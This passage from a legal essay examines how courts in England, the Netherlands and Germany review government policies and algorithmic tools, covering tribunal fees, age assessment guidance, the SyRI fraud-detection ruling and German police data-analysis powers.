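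The court also thought that a threshold of 23 or 25 might itself be unlawful, because Parliament had set the age at 18 and officers using a higher one would treat many adults as children. As in the screening example, moving the decision threshold to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other. The court was right that somebody has to choose between them, and that Underhill's solution had a drawback, since councils would have to house more adults in places meant for children. But criterion C already favoured one kind of mistake over the other by requiring officers to be very sure, and Underhill wanted the government to tell officers how much caution that involved. His reading of "significantly" seems more practical than the Supreme Court's, although it gives judges more say over how ministers write guidance.

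After *BF*, a claimant cannot succeed just by proving that officials following a policy will make unlawful mistakes, even if the mistakes are numerous and predictable. She must also connect the mistakes to something the policy requires.

### Fees that kept workers out of tribunals

Statistical evidence has been more successful in cases about access to justice. In 2013 the government introduced fees for employment tribunals, which had been free for workers to use. According to Counsel's *The many not the few*, taking a claim to a hearing cost between £390 and £1,200, and an appeal cost another £1,600. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees and lost in the lower courts, but won in the UK Supreme Court in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). Ford, a legal scholar, notes that few commentators had predicted this result. The test was whether the fees created a real risk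 that some people would effectively be unable to bring a claim.

The evidence included a fall of about two-thirds in tribunal claims after the fees came in. A fall alone does not prove that anyone was unable to pay, since some workers may have settled their disputes or dropped weak claims. But this fall was so sharp, large and lasting that the court concluded a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable.

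The other part was a set of worked budgets for imaginary households. These compared the income of a typical low-paid or middle-income worker with what the household needed for an acceptable standard of living, and showed what it would have to give up to pay the fee. As a simple illustration, a family with £100 a month to spare would need all of it for a year to pay £1,200. The court held that a fee is unaffordable if households on low to middle incomes can pay it only by sacrificing ordinary and reasonable spending.

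Even a worker who could afford the fee might have had no sensible reason to pay it. A person owed a few hundred pounds had to risk £390 or more. According to Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*, only half of successful claimants received their award in full, and about a third received nothing.

Fry (2017), in *Fall-out from Unison*, objected that the Supreme Court had accepted hypothetical examples and assumptions in place of actual evidence. This objection undervalues the budgets. A fee and a wage are known quantities, and a judge can check the subtraction. The budgets could not show how many people were in that position, but the test did not require a precise number, and the fall in claims suggested that there were many. Budgets are also useful to anyone who wants to challenge a system early. The union could have prepared them as soon as the government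 published the fees, whereas the fall in claims appeared only after the fees took effect.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal relied on the principle of access to justice to rule a Home Office policy on removing migrants unlawful. BBC News' *Home Office policy for removing migrants unlawful, court rules* reported that officials had used the policy in 40,000 cases and that it risked removing people with a right to stay before a court could consider their claims. Lord Burnett, who sat on that court, later wrote *R (A)* and *BF* with Lord Sales, so opposing judicial views alone do not explain the two lines of cases. In *BF* they explained that the age policy, unlike the tribunal fees, did nothing to stop anyone from going to court.

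### Whether judges can assess statistical risk

Daly doubts that the Supreme Court has removed numbers from the test for policies. To decide whether guidance is misleading, a judge has to consider who will read it and how they will probably use it. To find "a material and identifiable number" of unlawful cases, the judge has to predict roughly how many there will be. Daly accepts that a judge can do this without statistics, by reading the policy when it comes out, but still regards the prediction as a judgment about quantity.

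Knight and Moffett (2021), barristers who represented the Home Secretary in *R (A)*, summarise the opposing argument that "unacceptable risk" would be a vague and unprincipled test if it stood alone. That criticism is fair, but "material" is not much more precise. The new test is clearer mainly because the mistakes must follow from what the policy requires. It still doesn't specify how many mistakes make a policy unlawful.

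The old test combined two questions, how often the system goes wrong and how often is too often. Judges have handled the first reasonably well. In *UNISON* they drew a cautious conclusion from a very large change, and in *BF* Underhill noticed that the sample was not representative. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to draw conclusions about the government's handling of children's asylum claims from statistics that he did not consider safe or reliable. Judges can also hear from experts. The second question is harder for them because it requires a choice between different kinds of harm, and Parliament has rarely set a figure. The Supreme Court's concern about intruding on government is stronger here. Yet judges are capable of making such choices, since they make comparable ones when they decide whether an interference with privacy is proportionate.

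*R (A)* may even help some early challenges. Daly points out that a government often calls a claim premature because nobody has yet made a decision under the policy and the risk may never materialise. That objection is no longer persuasive if the judge only has to compare the policy with the law, because a claimant can ask for that comparison on the day the authority publishes the policy.

Later cases show that claimants can still win, particularly when they can point to an instruction to act unlawfully. Doughty Street Chambers describes a case about guidance for officials who identify victims of trafficking. Under the guidance, officials must not reconsider a decision if the person faced removal to France, but the court held that the law sometimes required them to do so when new evidence emerged. The guidance therefore instructed officials to act unlawfully, and it failed under *R (A)*.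 Claimants can also argue under human rights law that a policy is disproportionate, without having to show that it instructs anyone to break some other law. In December 2021, in *Miller v College of Policing*, the Court of Appeal held that national police guidance on recording hate incidents was unlawful because it interfered too much with freedom of expression.

### The tests applied to the screening tool

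The benefits tool in the earlier example flags 1,990 honest claimants along with 450 people who committed fraud. Wrongly flagging someone is not in itself unlawful, because the law often allows officials to investigate people who turn out to have done nothing wrong. An arrest on reasonable suspicion, for example, does not become unlawful because the suspect is innocent. To prove an unlawful act, a person challenging the tool must show that the agency breached a duty, for example by stopping a payment without a hearing, refusing money to someone who is entitled to it, discriminating, or using data without justification. In *BF*, by contrast, the statute made the child's mistaken detention itself unlawful.

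Suppose first that an official checks every flagged file and payments continue in the meantime. This system would probably pass the test in *Refugee Legal Centre*. The tool makes many mistakes, but the official has a chance to correct them before they do much damage. That is the capacity to react required by the fifth proposition in *Detention Action*. The claim under *R (A)* would be weaker still, since nobody has told the official to do anything unlawful.

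Now suppose officials checking the flags clear 90% of the honest people but wrongly stop the payments of the other 199. The Court of Appeal in *BF* would have asked whether better instructions could have prevented some of these mistakes. If the agency told its staff that the tool was 98% accurate, but not that about 82% of its flags were wrong, they might trust it far too much. That omission resembles the missing margin of error in the age policy, and it might have made the instructions unlawful under the Court of Appeal's test. Under the Supreme Court's test, the instructions would probably be lawful as long as staff had to decide for themselves whether each person was entitled to the benefit, so the 199 people would have to appeal individually.

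The result changes if the agency stops payments as soon as the tool flags someone and gives the person two working days to object. Few people could collect bank statements and find an adviser in that time, so the reasoning in *Detention Action* would help them, although a court might not demand the very high standard of fairness that applies to asylum. If the law entitles claimants to a proper hearing before they lose the money, the agency's instructions also contradict the law, and the policy is unlawful under *R (A)*. In that case the error rate does not matter, because the agency owes a fair procedure to people who have committed fraud as well as to honest claimants. It would treat all 2,440 people unfairly, not only the 1,990 honest ones.

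*UNISON* would apply if the agency made it too expensive or difficult to reach a tribunal. As evidence, the claimant could use household budgets before the tool was in use and a fall in appeals afterwards. But the principle protects her access to the tribunal, so it would not justify striking down a tool merely for being inaccurate.

*BF* is a less natural guide if the software stops the payment itself, with no official involved. The Supreme Court distinguished between a lawful instruction and the mistakes of those who carry it out. The software has no separate duty that it could misunderstand, and it applies the agency's rule exactly as the agency set it. If the rule is to stop every flagged payment, 1,990 people who are entitled to their money will lose it when the system works as designed. A claimant could argue that this follows from the policy's requirements and that the agency's own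 tests made the number clear at the outset. The agency would reply that this is the statistical exercise the court wanted to avoid. The claimant has the better argument, because she would be relying on the agency's own measurement, not asking the judge to guess how officials might behave. Lord Sales has since suggested shifting more of the burden of explaining an algorithm to the authority that uses it.

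## Evidence from the legal text and the State's secrecy in the SyRI case

The organisations that challenged SyRI had no error rate for the system and could not point to anyone it had wrongly flagged. They won in February 2020 mainly because the State would not explain how the system worked. The Hague District Court relied on the text of the legislation, official opinions about it and the gaps in the State's account.

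### How SyRI selected people

SyRI stands for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system. It developed from a 2003 agreement between Dutch agencies to fight fraud together. In an early project called Waterproof, officials used water consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. SyRI got its own legal basis in January 2014. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports that parliament passed the legislation without debate. The data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both objected that the proposals hardly limited the data agencies could collect.

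A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies formed a partnership and asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run the system. Municipalities, two national benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. The police and public prosecutors could not supply data, but they could ask for reports about individuals.

The partners could draw on 17 categories of data. These covered a person's work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pension, benefits, education funding, fines and record of complying with the law, as well as whether they had health insurance or had to take a civic integration course.

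The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation, combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes (pseudonymisation). It kept a key linking each code to a person, so the data were not anonymous. Its software compared the coded records with a risk model, a set of indicators chosen in advance, and produced a list of potential hits. The foundation then decoded the records on that list and sent them to the analysis unit of the labour inspectorate.

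Staff there looked for people the model had wrongly flagged or missed, and decided who was worth investigating. The minister sent the partners a risk report on each person they selected and could keep it in a register for up to two years. A report could not justify a penalty by itself, but could lead to an investigation.

The government gave only a few examples of indicators. These included two benefit claimants living together while registered at different addresses, someone's bank balance growing very fast within a year, and a person having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time.

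During the case the State added that the model awarded points for each indicator, and that a record became a potential hit only if its score reached a cut-off. An indicator earned more points the less likely it was to occur. But a rarer indicator is not necessarily a better sign of fraud. Suppose, as in the earlier screening example, that 500 of 100,000 claimants have committed fraud. Indicator A applies to 1,000 claimants, 10 of them fraudulent, and indicator B applies to 10,000, of whom 250 are fraudulent. A is ten times rarer and would earn more points, yet only 1% of the claimants it applies to have committed fraud, compared with 2.5% for B. The State said the score also depended on other factors. Without knowing them, nobody outside government could tell whether SyRI gave more points to weaker signs of fraud.

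At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The claimants objected that officials who search mainly in such areas will find more irregularities there, and that the results will then seem to confirm the areas' bad reputation.

### What the judges had to go on

The main evidence was the legislation, which showed the judges which data the partners were allowed to use, whom they had to inform and what kinds of model they could build. The judges could not find out which indicators the model contained, what type of algorithm it used or how the inspectorate analysed the hits.

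The Council of State had commented on SyRI in 2014 and in a later opinion on digital government. It could hardly think of any personal data that the list of categories would not cover. It also warned that profiling can attribute a group's general characteristics to an individual.

In an October 2019 letter to parliament on the risks of government data analysis, the Minister for Legal Protection acknowledged that analyses based on profiling can have discriminatory effects and attribute characteristics to people incorrectly. This admission was about profiling as a method and did not show that SyRI discriminated against anyone, but it made it hard for the State to dismiss the risk as imaginary.

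Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a written submission, which is unusual in Dutch litigation. The American Society of International Law quotes his warning that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights", especially for the poorest. According to an OpenGlobalRights article by the head of a New York University project that helped prepare the submission, the case had begun as a fairly conventional privacy claim, and Alston drew attention to the treatment of poor neighbourhoods. He also pointed out that comparable systems for detecting tax fraud by better-off people had met fierce opposition and soon disappeared. The submission argued about who bore the burden of SyRI and did not measure the system's errors.

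The State relied on its own assurances that SyRI compared existing files using a "simple decision tree", that the labour inspectorate had validated the risk models, and that experience had shown the indicators could reveal fraud. It would not disclose the details because people could then adjust their behaviour. State Secretary Tamara van Ark had given parliament the same reason in Buitenweg and Van Ark (2018), her answers to questions from the MP Kathalijne Buitenweg. She said that unhindered detection of offences outweighed the general interest in openness.

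### From secrecy to insufficient safeguards

Both sides accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the dispute was about whether Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allowed the interference. The judges said they could not assess whether the State's description of SyRI was correct, because the State had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators and had offered no other objectively verifiable information. They also could not see how the model had been validated, so they could not treat the validation as proof that it worked.

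The court then asked whether the secrecy concealed a real danger. Because SyRI used risk profiles and could process very large amounts of data, including sensitive data, the court saw a risk that it would inadvertently make connections based on bias, for example against people with a low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. The court did not find it necessarily disproportionate to use SyRI only in problem districts, but it considered this practice alongside the risk of bias.

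The court next looked for something in the legislation that would remove the danger, but could not tell whether it was there, because any protection against bias would depend on the indicators, the model and the inspectorate's analysis, all of which were secret. The human check did not resolve this, because the inspectorate's method of making the final selection was also secret. The data protection authority supervised the system only in general terms and after the event. The court concluded that the legislation gave it too little basis for finding that the interference would always be proportionate.

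The judges held that a law permitting such an intrusive system had to contain enough safeguards, and that nobody could establish whether this law did. They did not infer from the State's silence that the model was biased. The claimants still had to show a realistic risk of bias, and the official warnings and the choice of districts helped them do so.

The court found it difficult to see how someone could defend herself against a SyRI risk report without knowing how the system had produced it. Because of this secrecy, even people whom SyRI had processed but not flagged could not check whether the State had been right to use their data.

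The approach differs sharply from the English test in *R (A)*. The SyRI legislation did not authorise or encourage anyone to discriminate, so under that test its lack of information about indicators would probably have helped the State, even though it counted against the State under Article 8.

Legal scholars have questioned the court's use of principles from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to interpret Article 8. These principles require transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for specified purposes) and data minimisation (using no more than necessary). In a commentary for the Dutch law reports, Dommering (2020) calls this approach circular. He argues that EU law takes the Convention as its minimum and may go further, but that its extra protections do not then become part of the Convention. He thinks the court should also have found a breach of EU law itself.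 Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find the approach slightly strange but see no major problem with it.

Dommering's objection is persuasive as a matter of legal method, but it probably would not have changed the result. The Hague court also relied on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a case about stored fingerprints and DNA. In that case, the European Court of Human Rights held that the law must protect people against abuse and arbitrariness, and that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. The Netherlands claimed no such role with SyRI, but the Hague court held that it had the same responsibility.

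### No independent check beforehand

The court also found a weakness in how a project began, because nobody independent had to consider the combined effect of all the files. Each partner had to decide only whether it needed to supply its own data and whether any harm to the people concerned was proportionate. A tax record and a housing record may each seem reasonable to share, but together with debts, benefits and fines they give a detailed picture of someone's life. The court did not accept the partners' separate checks as a substitute for a review of the whole project.

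A national steering group advised the minister on each request, but its advice was not binding, and its members represented bodies that had their own interest in catching fraud. The labour inspectorate had a seat in the group, could join a project as a partner and made the final selection of people to report. The State did not explain how it kept these roles apart, so the judges could not assess whether the separation was adequate.

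The State pointed to earlier rulings in which Dutch courts had allowed agencies to link files to select people for inspection. The court distinguished those cases from SyRI because they involved limited sets of data and used profiles justified by objective criteria. It did not object to risk profiles as such.

The State also defended its failure to carry out an impact assessment for each project. It had done one for the legislation as a whole, and the GDPR makes an exception for processing regulated by a law if lawmakers have already assessed it. The court accepted that this exception exists, but the State had done its assessment before the GDPR applied, and the judges could not tell whether it met the new requirements. The State also had not explained why it didn't assess projects individually, given how intrusive they were and that there had been only five since the legislation took effect.

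After finding a violation of Article 8, the court expressly declined to decide whether SyRI complied with specific GDPR provisions, so it did not rule that the State had breached the article on impact assessments. The court discussed the missing assessments as part of the weak prior checks, and the ruling does not establish that a missing assessment alone makes a system unlawful.

### Arguments the claimants lost

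The claimants had described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning and data mining, techniques that find patterns in data without relying only on human-written rules. The court rejected part of this description. The legislation did not permit random collection, because its list of data categories was long but closed. The court also assumed, based on ministers' statements to parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning or data mining at the time.

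The court was reviewing what the law permitted, so the State's assurance about its current practice could not settle the matter. The legislation allowed officials to adjust the model and develop new ones, and it did not rule out deep learning. Accepting the assurance therefore made little difference, though it may seem inconsistent with the court's earlier statement that it could not verify the State's account.

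The court also accepted that there was a pressing social need for SyRI. The State had put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros. The claimants had not contested those figures. They suggested checking applications more strictly instead, but had not shown that this would make later detection unnecessary.

The claimants also argued that SyRI's projects had produced nothing. The court replied that the case law of the European Court of Human Rights did not require the State to establish a tool's effectiveness in advance. That is sensible for a new tool, because an authority cannot always know how well it will work before trying it. It is less convincing for SyRI, which had been available for about six years. A state that claims a serious intrusion is necessary should by then be able to show some benefit.

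The court left open whether SyRI made automated decisions of the kind the GDPR generally prohibits. But it found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even if no investigation followed, partly because the report could remain in the register for two years and the police could ask for it.

### What the court decided

The court declared that Section 65 of the act governing the benefit agencies and Chapter 5a of its accompanying decree had no binding effect because they violated Article 8. The ruling formally applied to the four organisations allowed to sue and the people whose interests they represented, which in practice meant almost everyone, since Privacy First acts for all citizens of the Netherlands. Section 64, which lets public bodies share data to fight fraud without using SyRI, remained in force.

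The judges did not examine the algorithm, find it biased or identify anyone it had harmed. SyRI had to stop because it no longer had a valid legal basis. The judgment contains no order to stop using it, although ASIL reported that the court had given one.

Although the claimants won largely because the risk model was secret, the court refused their request to make the State disclose the risk models from two projects. It said that they could use a separate procedure in the administrative courts and that the unlawfulness of the legislation did not oblige the State to show them the model. The court also refused to order the State to destroy all the data it had collected, partly because the request was too general.

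### Whether disclosure would have saved SyRI

The ruling gives so much weight to transparency that a government might conclude it only needs to publish its model. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, IAPP's summary of their article, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* criticizes calls for transparency more broadly for assuming that the problem is a lack of information. Publishing SyRI's indicators would not have made them accurate, and the State could have kept using them only in poor districts.

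Nobody outside government could have tested the indicators without seeing them. If the State had disclosed the points and the cut-off, a statistician with suitable data could have calculated how often the model flagged honest people, and whether it did so more often in some groups. The claimants could then have brought that evidence to court. Human Rights Watch (2020) stresses that, without this information, individuals found it almost impossible to challenge a decision to investigate them.

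Disclosure alone would probably not have been enough. It would have addressed the court's concern about the risk model, but not its concern that the partners could combine so much data without an independent review. The judges considered all these circumstances together, so they might have been more lenient about the others if the State had been more open. But they did not say that publishing the model would have made SyRI lawful.

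The State's fear that fraudsters would exploit the details is reasonable for some indicators. Someone who knew that garages counted, for example, could put them in a relative's name. This is a reason not to publish the model, but a weak reason to withhold it from judges or an independent inspector. A confidential outside review might have protected both the investigation and the people being investigated. The court left room for one when it said that the law needed either insight into the model or other safeguards to compensate for the lack of it.

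### What became known about SyRI's results

Van Ark explained her decision not to appeal in a letter to the lower house of parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen, sociale zekerheid* (2020). She wrote that no SyRI projects were running and that nobody had applied to start one for some time. She gave a practical reason as well as a legal one, admitting that SyRI had not proved itself efficient and effective at fighting fraud, and she planned to develop a new instrument. Because the State did not appeal, no higher court has reviewed the judgment's reasoning.

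The results of a project in Capelle aan den IJssel, a town near Rotterdam, support her assessment. According to Buitenweg and Van Ark, SyRI produced 137 risk reports there, and the project team received 41 addresses from them. In Buitenweg and Van Ark (2019), Van Ark, the state secretary, said the reports had played no part in the investigations because officials had filled in some data fields incorrectly. Buitenweg quoted a different explanation from a project report, that most of the information was already known or out of date. Van Ark confirmed in Buitenweg and Van Ark (2020) that, as far as she could establish, no investigation had followed from SyRI's reports in Capelle. She also apologised, in effect, for confusing parliament by using both a draft and the final version of the project report in her answers.

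Investigators in Capelle examined 113 address files and found no violation in 62 of them, or 55%. This widely repeated figure is not SyRI's error rate, as some people assumed. Van Ark explained that SyRI had not selected the files. The agencies had chosen them together under Section 64, which the court later left in force.

Her answers also revealed that the Benefits Intelligence Agency had failed to follow a safeguard requiring it to destroy its files within four weeks of passing on the potential hits. After the projects in Capelle and Eindhoven, it destroyed them almost a year and a half late. She said that only authorised staff had access to the files during that time, but the lapse supports the court's view that written rules are not enough without independent supervision.

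AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that only two of the five SyRI projects went ahead and that, according to the newspaper de Volkskrant, neither detected any new fraud. DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that Rotterdam's mayor had cancelled one of the projects in the summer of 2019 because "it went too far".

### Data sharing after the judgment

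Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the Dutch employment agency began to review its fraud detection in response to the ruling, and that many municipal councils questioned similar local systems. But Van Ark had told parliament that the joint anti-fraud projects would continue, which the court's treatment of Section 64 allowed.

Journalists later found that some of these projects closely resembled SyRI, so the practice the claimants had objected to continued for several years after the judgment ended SyRI itself. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction*, an investigation with the Dutch programme Argos, describes how agencies had profiled residents of dozens of low-income neighbourhoods, including Overvecht in Utrecht, using data such as water and electricity consumption, bank accounts and debts. One indicator was being a single mother who had a baby while on welfare.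 Some projects used a risk model that had contributed to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The minister responsible announced an external review, and according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), the government later decided to halt all neighbourhood-based projects to detect benefit fraud.

Meanwhile, the government was pursuing a law on data-sharing partnerships, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS). In May 2020 the coalition behind the SyRI case wrote to the cabinet about the bill, reminding ministers that they had chosen not to appeal the SyRI judgment (Platform Burgerrechten, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) describes the proposal as arguably more invasive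 than SyRI.

Their criticism concerned an early version of the bill, which the government then amended. Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* reports that the Council of State found the changes had largely met its requirements. The Senate passed the bill in June 2024. The trade union FNV and the National Client Participation Council, both of which had taken part in the SyRI case, still feared that the law would lead to new benefits scandals, according to Computable, a Dutch technology publication.

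The WGS has been in force since 1 March 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets and complex problems involving both care and public safety, so it is not a direct replacement for SyRI. According to Computable, people receive a notification when the partners exchange their data, which the SyRI legislation did not require. Parliament also passed an amendment to ensure that it is involved before the government adds other partnerships. Under the proposal described in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2023), a minister could act alone to add one only in an urgent situation.

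## Evidence from powers that had not yet been used

SyRI had been used in a few projects before the judges in The Hague reviewed it. Other claimants have sued over powers that had not yet been used, or within days of an announcement. The judges in those cases had to rely on what the law permitted and what officials and experts expected to happen.

### One power in use and one on paper

In 2018 the German state of Hesse passed a provision that let its police link separate databases and search them together. Hamburg copied most of the wording into its own police law, which took effect on 24 December 2019. Both provisions allowed automated analysis to avert a danger to certain interests and to prevent serious crimes before any particular danger had arisen. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) considered the second purpose in *Automated data analysis*, its judgment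 of 16 February 2023.

Hesse bought the Gotham software from the American company Palantir in 2017. By the time of the hearing, 2,099 people had access to it and the police used it in about 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 of them precautionary. Hamburg's police had never used their power. In the German text of the judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) records that the city had not tried to build a comparable platform. Bavaria had signed a contract that allowed other states to order a Palantir product without their own tender, but Hamburg had not decided whether to order one.

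Hamburg had no software to inspect, but the court reviewed its provision together with the other state's. The case is close to a controlled comparison because the two provisions had nearly the same wording, but the other state had a record of thousands of searches and Hamburg had none.

### Why the court heard a complaint about an unused power

People in Germany can bring a constitutional complaint directly against a statute, but they must normally show that it affects them personally, presently and directly. The constitutional court relaxes this rule for covert powers, much as the European Court of Human Rights does, and accepts complainants who can show some probability that the police will process information about them. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) is a German civil-liberties group that brings test cases. Its complaint against Hesse's police law, *Verfassungsbeschwerdeschrift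 HSOG*, has a separate section on how the law personally and presently affected the complainants.

The German time limit also pushes people to sue early, because a complaint against a statute must reach the court within a year of the statute taking effect, whether or not any official has used it. The Hamburg complaint arrived on 20 November 2020, about a month before the deadline. According to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, the group prepared it with a journalists' union and several lawyers' and civil-rights associations. If they had waited for Hamburg's first search, they would have been too late. In England, by contrast, a court may find an early claim premature.

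The court agreed to consider the precautionary power because it might violate the complainants' right to informational self-determination, the constitutional right to decide how others use one's personal data. It rejected the other complaints as inadmissible, including those about transparency, oversight and safeguards for artificial intelligence. The Hamburg complainants had argued that an independent body should check such systems before and during their use. But the complainants had not explained in enough detail what the constitution required, or why other police and data protection laws did not already provide the missing safeguards. A claimant without evidence of how a power works in practice therefore has more legal work to do, because she has to analyse the power together with every other law that might limit it.

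### How the court graded the intrusion

The judges accepted that automated analysis served a legitimate aim and could reveal signs of planned crimes that officers would otherwise miss. The dispute was about proportionality. The more seriously a power can intrude on people's lives, the stronger the reason the police must have before they use it. The court judged how serious the intrusion could be mainly by which data the police may use and which methods they may apply to it.

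The court asked where the data came from, how the authorities had obtained it and whom it concerned. A law intrudes less if it covers only police records about suspects and excludes biometric data, or if officers must add each file by hand. It intrudes more if it covers intelligence files, social media or the results of phone surveillance. Hesse's platform automatically imported the records in the state's case management system, which also held details of witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. The state's interior ministry told the court that nobody in those records was "uninvolved" as the police use the term.

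The least intrusive method is a simple cross-check, in which an officer enters a name and the software looks for matches. An open search, which looks for statistical patterns without starting from a known fact, is more intrusive. Software that only marks dangerous locations also intrudes less than software that rates how dangerous a person is. The court also considered the margin of error, the likelihood of discrimination and the difficulty of checking how the software reached its result.

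These factors determine what the law must require before the police run an analysis:

| Seriousness of the intrusion | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life or liberty |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or the protection of something especially important |
| No more insight than officers could realistically gain by hand, or results only about places | Possibly no more than respect for the purposes for which the authorities collected the data |

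A danger is identifiable only if specific facts, not general experience, indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who may be involved. Evidence that two known people are preparing to attack a railway station would be enough, but a general rise in burglaries would not.

Both provisions fell into the most serious category because they set almost no limits on data or methods. Yet they allowed precautionary analysis in any "justified individual case", a threshold far below an identifiable danger, so the court found both unconstitutional.

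### The most that the law allows

Hamburg's legislators had tried to limit the state's power by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation", to show that they did not want self-learning algorithms to assess people. The court found no significant difference between the two words. Both states also argued that their police did not intend to use the provisions fully and could not do so with the available technology. The court replied that it had to judge severity by "the interferences that are legally possible", including those that would become possible only with later technology. The Hague court had taken a similar view of methods that the SyRI legislation did not rule out.

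Judging a law by the most it allows makes it possible to review an unused power, because that limit is visible on the day the law takes effect. This may seem unfair to a police force that plans to use the power modestly, but a promise about current practice does not bind the next police chief or the next software contract. A state that intends to keep such a promise can write the limit into the law. Under the English test in *R (A)*, by contrast, a broadly worded power might pass.

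The evidence from Hesse cannot have been essential to the result, because the court also found Hamburg's power unconstitutional without any such evidence. It did weaken the state's claim that its practice was careful. It showed that officers were not labelling data by origin, although the law provided for labels, and that for some types of crime they simply assumed more offences would follow.

Expert evidence helped the judges understand what the wording would mean in practice. They heard three data protection commissioners and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. The federal commissioner explained that a single query for the phones connected to a mobile mast produces about 100,000 pieces of data. A judge who reads only the words "stored personal data" could easily underestimate how many uninvolved people they cover.

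### Self-learning systems and discrimination

The court saw a particular danger in systems that refine their own search profiles or create new ones. As such a system learns, it can move away from what its programmers wrote, and its results become harder to check. The state might lose control over it. The police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If legislators want to allow precautionary analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

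The judges took a more balanced view of discrimination than the complainants, saying that automation could prevent it but could also amplify it. This risk is less acceptable under the constitution the more the results disadvantage people on prohibited grounds, such as race or religion. Where software is used to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, safeguards must cover the quality and selection of the data.

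The court treated the possibility of discrimination as one factor that made the power more serious, so the complainants did not have to prove that any group would fare worse. A claimant who relies on a ban on discrimination would normally have to prove that. The court did not find that Hesse's software discriminated, and Hamburg had no software to test.

### Different remedies for the same defect

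The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void. It found no evidence that the police meant to use the power in the short or medium term, so nobody would lose anything without it.

Hesse's provision was also unconstitutional, but the court let it remain in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest because the police relied on it. In the meantime, officers could use it only if they suspected, based on specific facts, that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and if they expected similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They also had to give written reasons in each case and leave out data from phone surveillance, undercover agents and other especially intrusive sources.

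An early challenge may therefore win a more complete remedy, because the authority does not yet depend on the power. The victory in Hamburg was limited, however, because the power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force and the city could pass a narrower law on precautionary analysis.

### German laws and complaints since 2023

The ruling encouraged legislators to write new powers. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of federal and state legislation, and constitutional complaints already pending against two of the new laws. He sees the 2023 judgment as part of a long pattern. In almost three dozen earlier cases about the security authorities' data powers, the court also asked for amendments without rejecting the method altogether.

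One of the later complaints challenges a Bavarian police power that, unlike Hamburg's, was already in use. Moini filed the complaint on behalf of eight people in July 2025 (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2025). Under this power, the police use VeRA, a platform based on Palantir's Gotham software, according to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria*. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Black box Palantir* argues that the software can draw in people whom the police have never suspected, and that the law does not protect them against discrimination.

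An earlier complaint ended without a second major ruling. According to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the complaint challenged North Rhine-Westphalia's law in October 2022, and the state amended that law extensively in late 2025. The Federal Constitutional Court declined to rule on the complaint in February 2026. A government can thus amend a law while judges are still considering it, which may help the people affected but leaves the legal questions open.

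*Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (Botta, 2026) argues that the police already intrude seriously on people's rights when they merge their files into a permanent pool, before anyone runs an analysis. It considers the current laws unconstitutional because they set no threshold for adding data to the pool and no limit on how long the data stays there. If the court agreed, a claimant could challenge the preparation of a system as an actual interference, without having to predict how the police would use it. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) examines drafts that would give similar powers to the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office, and finds that the drafts leave important questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies unanswered.

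### Scotland's named persons

The UK Supreme Court took a different approach in *Christian Institute v Lord Advocate* (2016). Under a 2014 Scottish statute, every child would have a "named person", usually a health visitor or senior teacher, who would look out for the child's wellbeing. Public bodies and the named person would have to share information with each other if it was likely to be relevant. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2016) lists the claimants as four charities and three parents. *Supreme Court rules against Named Person scheme* (2016), by CARE, one of the charities, gives the planned starting date as 31 August 2016, about a month after the judgment.

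The claimants argued that the scheme would interfere disproportionately with family life. The court said that such an argument is hard to win before a law is in use. Legislation survives if officials can operate it without unjustified interference in all or almost all cases. The judges could foresee that officials would sometimes share too much information, but the scheme passed this test because it had a legitimate aim and a careful official could operate it lawfully.

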